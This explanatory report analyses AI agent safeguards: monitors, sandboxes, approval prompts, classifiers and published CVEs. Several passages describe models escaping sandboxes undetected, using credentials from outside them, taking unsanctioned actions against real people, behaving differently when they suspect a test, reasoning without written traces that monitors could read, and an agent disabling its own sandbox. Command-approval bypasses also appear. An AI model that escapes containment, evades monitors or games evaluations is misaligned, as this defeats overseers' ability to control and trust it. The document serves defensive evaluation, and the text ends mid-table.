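A hostile model has one disadvantage compared with an outside attacker, who can plant instructions in web pages and try hundreds of times. If an agent's operator shuts it down the first time a monitor flags it, the agent can't try again after being caught. A monitor that misses 20.8% of attempts therefore leaves the agent about a 21% chance of causing the harm. If nobody acts on the alert, the agent can keep trying and no longer has this disadvantage.

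Coverage is as important here as it is for a policy gate, since a monitor can't flag activity it doesn't cover. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI replied that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, which METR had not evaluated, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). A week later, OpenAI described its current layers of monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

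The results of control evaluations also go out of date as models improve. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six. A model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for such a monitor to read. In AISI's technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

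### The model's own restraint

A model may refrain from a harmful action that nothing prevents it from taking. This restraint comes from training and is itself a safeguard. OpenAI treats it as one in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists model alignment separately from sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Restraint and containment need separate tests because they contribute to safety in different ways. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in a share $a$ of runs, and a share $b$ of those attempts succeed, the rate of harm is

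$$p = a \times b.$$

Restraint lowers $a$, and a sandbox or gate lowers $b$. A low rate of harm could come from either, so an experimenter has to hold one fixed to measure the other.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The sandbox was weak for all three, so the 92% fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 reflects a change in the models. The fall is evidence that $a$ decreased in those scenarios, but it doesn't measure how many attempts a properly built sandbox would stop. The 39% also isn't evidence that Anthropic's products have weak sandboxes,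 because Anthropic made the openings in this one on purpose.

AISI ran a test that comes closer to measuring $b$. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in the sandbox with the weakest protection, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs ($0.36 \times 0.45$). The refusals prevented more escapes than the sandbox and monitor did, since the rate might have been 45% without the refusals and would have been 36% without the sandbox and monitor. This comparison assumes that the model would have succeeded equally often in the runs it refused.

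Combining this 45% with the 3.1% from Anthropic's test would be a mistake, because AISI's researchers asked the model to escape, while Anthropic measured what models did when nobody had asked them to.

A 2026 AISI test relied largely on the model's restraint for safety. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and the developer's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In a separate set of cyber tests, every model sometimes attempted to cheat, and AISI said one attempt could have succeeded if the test infrastructure had not been built securely. In its October account of the first incident, AISI (2026) stated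 that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### Models that suspect a test

The main problem with evidence of a model's restraint is that the model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

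Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 reports a stricter measure, which counts the cases where the model acted on the idea that it was being tested, not just those where it considered it. Using tools that inspect a model's internal workings, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse in real use or by how much.

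Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects it might be in a test, and that it suspects this in 96% of test runs. A thousand runs without a failure would normally put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But only 40 of those runs would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%. Nobody has shown that any model changes its behavior this completely, and the true loss of information is probably smaller.

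There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes a joint study with OpenAI of training meant to reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly departs from its instructions. Over the training, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of cases in which o3 mentioned being in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers think greater awareness probably caused part of the improvement, but don't say how much. Anthropic and AISI similarly disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up work on the 2026 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated.

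Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. The model gave invalid reasons for this belief, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a suspicious model calls for more caution, because the model may behave worse when it is no longer suspicious.

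Such a belief can be dangerous outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains a method OpenAI developed, called deployment simulation. Researchers take real conversations with identifying details removed, keep the opening turns and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI found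 that this realistic context seems to make models significantly less aware of being tested. But the method is best at finding problems that already occur fairly often. An airline that replayed a month of baggage questions might find no case in which a customer tried to talk the agent into cancelling a stranger's flight.

Evaluation awareness matters much less for a gate outside the model. The airline's gate applies its rule to each request to change a booking, whether or not the model has detected signs of a test. A tester can send the request without running a model, as Jing did with the 61 fixed cases. A model-based judge doesn't offer the same assurance, because it is also a language model and might respond to signs of a test.

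A well-behaved model can be a poor test of a gate, even one made of ordinary code. The model may not look for routes around the gate, so its clean runs are weak evidence that the gate covers them all. It may also attempt nothing that the gate would have to block. Removing the gate in an ablation would then change nothing, and a gate that matters in real use would look decorative.

### Cost and time to defeat

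Some security specialists argue that a determined attacker can defeat any safeguard. If they are right, a successful attack can't by itself prove that a safeguard is decorative, because every safeguard would then count as decorative. Whether a safeguard is load-bearing depends on the threat model, and a filter that an expert can beat in an afternoon may still stop most accidents and casual attempts. Nasr and colleagues accept this for classifiers, which they describe as limited but still useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

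Their own study gave attackers ample computing power, as is usual in security research, to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They also argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day shouldn't be compared with encryption, which can remain secure because nobody has enough computing power to break it. That standard is reasonable when one successful attack would be a disaster. For lesser harms, a day on a cluster may cost more than the attack is worth.

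A safeguard can prevent harm by making attacks too expensive. In a simple model, each attempt costs an attacker $c$ and succeeds with independent probability $q$, so the expected cost of one success is $c/q$. Suppose a false refund from the airline is worth $300 to a fraudster and each attempt takes $2 worth of time. If 1% of attempts get through, a success costs $200 on average and the fraud is profitable. If the airline improves its filter so that only 0.5% get through, a success costs $400, and a fraudster who only wants the money will give up. Anyone willing to lose money could still beat the filter.

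AISI has measured how many working hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an improvement of about 40 times, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. AISI could still bypass every system it tested, so recording only whether each one was broken would have hidden the improvement.

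An attack that takes hours of failed attempts also gives defenders a chance to stop it, because an operator who watches for repeated failures can close the account before an attempt succeeds. Difficulty can help in the same way against a model. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's simulated sandboxes, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. By contrast, Roth's auditors needed no special knowledge or training to get past airport checkpoints.

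Attackers can reuse an attack once they find it, so a 40-fold increase in the time to find one doesn't mean a 40-fold reduction in harm. If the fraudster in the example spends $400 finding wording that works and then uses it for 50 refunds before the airline notices, the search costs $8 per refund. The next attacker may pay even less if somebody publishes the flaw.

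## What published vulnerabilities show about agent safeguards

Security researchers also attack agents that are already on sale, and many of the flaws they find appear in public records. The records from 2025 and 2026 include failures of approval prompts, command lists and sandboxes in several of the most popular coding agents, but they are a poor guide to which products are safest.

### What an entry establishes

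The main public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A security advisory is a notice to users, usually from the product's maker or the person who found the flaw, that lists the affected versions and explains what to do. Many organisations can issue CVE numbers, including software makers such as JetBrains, which issued MITRE's *CVE-2026-41153* (2026) for its own coding agent, Junie. GitHub, which hosts software projects, and the security company VulnCheck also issue them for flaws in other people's products.

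*CVE-2026-48124*, a typical entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Before version 3.0.0, Cursor could run commands listed in a project's settings file without asking the user, and the agent could create that file. According to Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026), GitHub published the entry on 15 June 2026 with a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

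A published vulnerability entry establishes that a stated boundary did not hold in certain versions of a product. One working demonstration is enough to show this, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone has crossed the boundary in practice. For example, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) describes a flaw in the coding agent Roo Code with a severity of 8.1, no known exploitation, and an estimated 0.4% chance that anyone would exploit it in the next 30 days.

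A safeguard with a known bypass can still prevent accidents, because a model that has misunderstood a request is unlikely to write its command in the one form that the safeguard parses incorrectly.

Some entries are too brief to show which safeguard failed. In its one-sentence description of a Junie vulnerability, JetBrains wrote that "command execution was possible via malicious project file". A reader can't tell from this whether an approval prompt failed or there was no prompt.

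### Approvals that did not cover what ran

Five advisories about coding agents and a toolkit for building them appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. The German article *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a common pattern in which the software checks one thing and then runs another.

| Product | Affected versions | Fix | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Before 2.25.4 | 2.25.4, 12 September | The approval check misread some commands |
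| Roo Code | All, up to 3.54.0 | None, project ended in May | The approval check misread some commands |
| Junie CLI | Before 26.8.3 | 26.8.3 | A project's own settings could start programs |
| ZCode | 3.11.2.6792 | Unclear | A project's own settings could start programs |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Before 0.2.121 | 0.2.121, 17 July | The toolkit passed on a session ID without checking it |

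The pattern fits Mistral Vibe and Roo Code best. Both let the user approve harmless commands in advance. The harness checks each command the agent proposes against the approved list, and then a shell, the part of the operating system that runs typed commands, runs it. The harness and the shell interpreted some commands differently, so the harness could approve a harmless command while the shell ran something else. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* classes a related flaw as an "Interpretation Conflict". HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports a similar problem in Cursor versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0.

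These checks ran every time but did not work correctly. A test that checked only the gate's decisions could miss the failure, because the decision was right for the command as the harness had parsed it. Jing had to give a gate the contents of each script for much the same reason.

Junie CLI and ZCode, by contrast, had no approval step to bypass at the vulnerable point, Cornelißen notes. Both could start programs named in the settings of a project that the user had just opened, without asking first. ZCode did so through MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A more accurate approval check would not have helped, because no check covered these launches.

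The Claude Agent SDK, the toolkit in the table, accepted an ID for the session that an application wanted to resume. Certain values of that ID could change how the agent program started, outside the toolkit's permission rules. The advisory rates the flaw critical, but it affected only applications that accepted session IDs from outsiders. An airline would have been exposed if it took the ID from a customer's browser instead of creating and storing the IDs itself.

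A product can also have a safeguard in one mode but not in another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it connects to MCP servers listed in a project, but Cornelißen points out that it can't ask when it runs without a user present. According to its documentation, it then loads those servers without approval. A company that tested the approval prompt only on a developer's laptop would not have learned whether its automated runs were protected.

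Approval can also come too late. Rashidi confirmed four patched CVEs in the US database as part of the review of 39 papers, and two of them concern the moment when a Claude Code user opens an unfamiliar project:

- CVE-2025-59536 (severity 8.8) let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.
- CVE-2026-21852 (severity 7.5) let a project send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user had confirmed that trust. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

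The third is a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft fixed in Visual Studio 17.14.12. The fourth, CVE-2024-21626, is in runc, which many agent sandboxes use to run containers. It predates most coding agents, and only the other three flaws are in agent products. Rashidi checked the database entries but did not reproduce the flaws.

Both Claude Code flaws resemble a well-known error in which a program checks something and acts on it later. Rashidi argues that researchers study this error under separate names. Some examine agents that read a file or web page and act after it has changed, while others examine tools that an agent approves once and trusts on every later use. Neither group cites the other in the papers reviewed, although checking again right before acting might help with both.

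### Restrictions that the agent could change

Anderson's standard requires a safeguard to be tamper-proof. The sandbox in DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's open-source tool for running coding agents on a developer's own computer, did not meet it. The sandbox was supposed to stop an agent from writing files outside its working folder, but the agent could turn it off. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that the default installation was vulnerable until DeepSeek fixed it on 27 August. Releases from 0.1.2-alpha.2 onward include the fix. VulnCheck published the flaw as CVE-2026-82533 on 8 September, with a severity of 9.4.

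The software that controlled the sandbox was reachable from inside it and required no password or key. An approval prompt appeared only when a command requested more access than the session already had, and changing the session's own setting did not count as such a request. The sandbox and the prompt failed together because both depended on a setting that the agent could change.

OX Research, the security company that found the flaw, included a control in its demonstration. It started two sessions with the same default settings and gave both the same command, which tried to write outside the working folder. The write succeeded in the session where the agent had turned off the sandbox and failed in the other. This very small ablation shows that the sandbox could prevent that write as long as the agent left it on, which the successful write alone could not have shown. Two runs are informative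 here because a sandbox made of ordinary code should treat the same command the same way each time.

The CVE entry describes the weak check on who could reach the control software rather than the sandbox failure, so anyone who searched the catalogue only for sandbox failures could miss one of the clearest examples. The weak check could also have let in an outsider if the user had made the software reachable from another computer. DeepSeek's documentation stated that the sandbox did not restrict reading files or using the network, so an agent could have sent out private data without changing the sandbox setting.

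Cursor had a related flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50548*, an agent in versions before 3.0 could change which folder the sandbox treated as its working folder, and so gain permission to write elsewhere without turning the sandbox off. It could then replace part of the sandbox software.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to protect the computer it runs on. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of the findings, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later trusted that file and acted on it.

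Code editors contain many programs that read a project's settings files to find out how to build it, test it or track its changes. Some of those settings can start other software. People used to write most of these files themselves, but an agent that can edit anything in the project folder can edit them too. A rule that confines the agent to that folder therefore doesn't stop it from affecting things outside it.

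| Product | What the boundary did not cover | Maker's response as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings for automatic commands | Patched in 3.0.0, CVE issued |
| Cursor | The project's Python installation | Fixed, advisory issued |
| Cursor | Settings for Git, which tracks changes to code | Patched in 3.0.0, CVE pending |
| Antigravity | Settings for the editor's tasks | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
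| Codex CLI | Side effects of a command approved by name | Patched in 0.95.0, CVE pending |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A privileged service on the same computer | Fixed, advisory issued |
| Antigravity | Operating-system features missing from a denylist | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

Only the first four rows are cases of a trusted program acting on the agent's files. The Codex flaw was an approval error like the October ones. The privileged service could do things for the agent that the sandbox would have blocked. This failure resembles the OpenAI incident described earlier, in which agents reached the internet through a shared software-package service.

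Google classed the two Antigravity findings as "other valid security vulnerabilities" but lowered their severity rating because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them, and that the researchers consider trusting a poisoned project an everyday risk for people who use these agents. Developers often download other people's code, so the condition is easy to meet. Google's rating could still be reasonable if few of those projects contain an attack, but neither side has published a figure.

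Pillar Security, which did the research, sells a product that watches for this kind of handover between an agent and other software. It has a commercial reason to stress the danger, although the fixes by Cursor and OpenAI confirm that much of the problem was real. A sandbox still stops a confused agent from deleting a folder elsewhere on the computer, even if the agent can write settings that an outside program will run. Pillar Security's *The Hook Was Already in the Workspace* goes too far when it argues that such a sandbox "has become advisory".

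### What a fix proves

A fix shows that the maker thought a flaw was worth correcting. To find out whether the fix works, somebody has to repeat the original demonstration on the new version.

When a patch makes more than one change, it may be unclear which one stops the attack. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that could let a hostile MCP server run code on a Windows user's computer. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Version 1.18.33 added a check on the web addresses that servers supply and updated the component that opens those addresses. Pillar's researchers say the address check can't stop the attack by itself and the protection comes from the updated component. If they are right, the check is decorative against this attack, and a developer who later kept it but went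 back to the old component would make OpenCode vulnerable again. Testing each change without the other would show which one stops the attack.

Whenever developers change a product, a regression test repeats a case that once failed, so the same flaw can't return unnoticed. Such a test has an advantage over most tests of safeguards because the old version of the product is a ready-made mutant, with a fault that occurred in practice rather than one invented for the test. If the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, the developers know that it can detect at least that fault.

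A regression test for a known flaw may detect little else. In version 3.26.0, Roo Code's makers fixed the check that decides whether a command is approved automatically. OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) records another fix to command approval in version 3.26.7, and at least three more entries in 2026 describe other ways the check could approve a command it should have refused. Regression tests for the earlier flaws could all have passed while the later ones remained. The repeated failures suggest that the weakness was in the design, which required the harness to predict how a shell would interpret any command.

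Cursor's protection of Git settings has a similar history. Version 2.5 stopped sandboxed agents from writing to those settings, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26268*, but Cursor needed another Git-related fix in version 3.0.0 after Pillar's report. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026) records a Git-related fix to Mistral Vibe in version 2.23.3, and The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws involving Git settings across seven coding agents, four of them unpatched when the article appeared in September. A maker that tests only for flaws reported in its own product will miss warnings its competitors have already published.

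### What CVE counts can show

It is tempting to compare products by counting their CVEs. A count depends on more than the number of flaws, however. If a product has $F$ flaws, researchers find and report a share $s$ of them, and a share $r$ of those reports lead to an entry, the expected number of entries is

$$F \times s \times r.$$

If a product has 10 flaws, researchers report 80% of them, and the maker records every report, it will have eight entries. If a second product has 40 flaws, researchers report 10% of them, and the maker records a fifth of those reports, it will probably have one entry or none. The second product will look much safer despite having four times as many flaws.

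*Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, shows how much $r$ can vary. The two Palo Alto Networks researchers reported more than 80 flaws in coding agents and counted 18 CVEs. Their breakdown by product accounts for 17 of the CVEs, and ten of those 17 were reserved numbers with no public entry yet.

| Product | Flaws they reported | CVEs, including reserved numbers |
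|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 3 | 2 |
| Cline | 2 | 2 |

Codex had no CVEs and Cline had more than Gemini CLI, but there were vulnerability reports for Codex, and fewer for Cline than for Gemini CLI. Report counts don't rank the products fairly either, because the researchers may have spent more time on some than on others, and one report can be far more serious than another. The researchers conclude that a coding agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities. They also say that most of the large companies fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers.

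The number of people looking for flaws can change while the product stays the same. Roo Code's last release, version 3.54.0, came out on 15 May 2026, and the project closed the next day. At that point its command check had at least two CVEs, both fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) added another in July, and more followed, including the one in October, although the code had not become any worse. The later entries do matter in one practical way, because nobody is going to fix the flaws they describe. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108* is labelled "Unsupported When Assigned".

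Rashidi describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that paid researchers for new flaws in several kinds of software, including coding agents. An entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so persuading the model to say something forbidden did not count, nor did attacks that needed permission checks to be off. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets, which were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that others had already reported to the maker. Such overlaps are a sign of close scrutiny and show that makers know about flaws that have not yet reached the public catalogue.

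Delays in publishing vulnerabilities add to the gap. DeepSeek fixed its flaw 12 days before the CVE entry appeared, and Anthropic fixed its toolkit three months before the advisory. Mindgard's *From Project Guidance to Command Execution* reports that JetBrains fixed its Junie flaw in December 2025, about four months before the entry appeared. Waiting gives users time to update before attackers learn the details, but any count of entries made during the wait will miss these flaws.

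A maker may also decide that a flaw needs no entry because the failed feature was never meant to be a security boundary. After HiddenLayer reported the flaw in Cursor's list of approved commands, Cursor replied that the list was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox instead. It still fixed the flaw, just over three months after the report. The reply is defensible as engineering, since an agent that keeps trying may well get past a list of commands, but it is less satisfactory for a user who turned on automatic approval because the list seemed to make it safe.

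Anomaly, the company that makes OpenCode, took a stronger version of this position. Poireault reports that it confirmed receiving Pillar's report but said that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It fixed the flaw on 28 September without a CVE or an advisory, although Pillar rated its severity at 9.8. Anomaly's position has some merit, because users who connect to a server have chosen to trust it to some extent, but trusting a server to supply tools is different from letting it run any code on their computers. Whoever was right about the threat model, the lack of a CVE meant that automatic scanners, which check for published entries, would not have warned users to update.

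Disagreement can also mean that an entry exists for something that may not be a vulnerability. VulnCheck issued one for Claude Code and its toolkit in April 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2026-35022* marks it "Disputed". To exploit the flaw, an attacker must already be able to influence the login settings. A simple count would give this entry the same weight as the sandbox failures that Cursor acknowledged and fixed.

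The number of published vulnerabilities is weak evidence about a product's safety, even though each undisputed entry is strong evidence of a specific flaw. A buyer can learn more by reading the entries, checking how quickly the maker responded, and asking which safeguards the maker regards as security boundaries. If the maker would not issue an advisory when a safeguard failed, a lack of advisories is no evidence that the safeguard works.

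### Authority that no patch removes

CVEs cover defects in products. Suppose an airline gives its help-page agent a staff login that can change any booking, and switches off approval prompts because they slow things down. The model, the harness and the booking system may all work as intended, so there is nothing to patch, but the agent could still misread a question and cancel a stranger's flight.

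Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, propose a name for this situation: an agentic posture vulnerability. Four conditions must hold:

- The combination of access and settings lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to a kind of task that people expect the agent to do.
- The agent can cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond what the agent was meant to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to control the agent's authority properly.

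In their example, a team of three developers had turned off approval for individual commands, and their computers held credentials for the company's live production databases. While helping to find bugs, two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. Both were temporary tables that a developer had recently made and planned to rebuild, so the deletions were authorised and the company lost no data. But no safeguard distinguished a temporary table from an essential one, so the company avoided losing data only because of what the agents happened to be working on.

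Salomon and colleagues want a company to keep one record open for the combination of access and settings behind the deletions. If it treated each deletion as a separate alert, it would investigate, find no harm and close the case. In their example, the company makes access to the production databases read-only by default, grants more only when a task needs it, and requires separate approval before any change to the structure of the data. It then retests every affected setup to confirm that the deletion is blocked or needs approval. Seeing no further deletions would not be enough, because the same access could cause a different kind of damage.

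That retest comes close to testing whether the new restriction is load-bearing, since it compares what the agent could do before and after. The proposal also lets a company resolve a record by accepting the risk for a set period. This may be a sensible business decision, but it leaves the harm just as likely, so a list of resolved records would need to separate reduced risks from accepted ones.

Rashidi points to a related gap in access-control research. One reviewed study measured how often coding agents take actions nobody asked for during harmless tasks. Removing an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. A permission list may not stop such actions, because the agent often already has permission for them. None of the access-control papers in the review tested whether its method would help prevent them. The review also found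 no study that compared sandboxes with access-control systems on the same attacks, so a buyer can't use it to judge which would prevent more harm. Rashidi describes the search as incomplete, so other papers may fill both gaps.

Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which sells security products for coding agents, so they have an interest in persuading companies that CVEs leave something out. Their position paper gives one anonymised example, whose records are confidential, and does not estimate how common the problem is. They list falsifiable predictions, including that reducing an agent's authority will prevent more kinds of risky action than a rule written for one observed command. Nobody has yet published a test of them.

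## What permission records, configurations and incidents show

A published vulnerability shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how it performs in daily use. Evidence about daily use comes from people's answers to approval prompts, the lists of forbidden commands they write, and the incidents companies report.

### What a high approval rate means

By default, Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. A rate this high suggests that many users were approving requests without reading them.

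They may well have been, but the approval rate can't show it. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Suppose a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and users refuse a share $r$ of the harmful ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The approval rate is

$$A = (1-h)(1-f) + h(1-r).$$

When $h$ is small, $A$ depends almost entirely on how users treat harmless requests. In one experiment, described below, reviewers refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, those reviewers would approve 91.3% of all requests. Reviewers who couldn't tell the two kinds apart, and refused 8.3% of both, would approve 91.7%. The prompt would stop more than five times as many harmful requests with the first group of reviewers, but the approval rates would differ by less than half a percentage point.

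The useful figure is $r$, the share of harmful requests that users refuse. It equals the fraction by which the permission prompt reduces the harmful actions it covers, as long as the agent doesn't achieve the same result another way after a refusal.

Anthropic has some better evidence of inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Even this comparison is indirect, because people may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

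A permission prompt also can't protect users who have turned it off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had chosen a setting that let the agent act without approval for each action. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

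### Whether people catch harmful requests

To measure $r$, researchers need to know which requests are harmful, so they usually plant some. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file that it has filled with raw invoice data, and nothing in the request reveals what the file contains.

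With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. A second group also saw the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5% of the harmful requests. A third group saw the same facts organised around the consequence of the action, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower in the third group to 3.8 points higher. The median decision took 33 seconds in the third group, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt.

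*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked 39.6%.

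The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at the time. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan measured departures from the assigned task, not harm. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because the later recruits all joined the group that wrote rules.

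Anthropic ran a much larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The figure is probably low partly because each tester faced a single dangerous request among many harmless ones, whereas half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful. Harmful requests are rare in real use too, so the 13.6% may be more realistic in that respect. But it may still be too low, because the testers were working in a test environment and had none of their own files to lose.

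Detecting a compromised agent may be harder still. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 participants used agents that an attacker had turned against them, and only 2.7% identified the deception. More information doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps, and that a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Many developers don't attempt a full review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work.

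### The classifier that replaced the prompts

In Anthropic's auto mode, a model-based classifier reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, but not edits inside the folder or actions that only read or search files.

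The classifier works in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reviews whatever the quick one flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. After a block, the agent may look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

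Anthropic measured these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Cases | Error rate, quick check | Error rate, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
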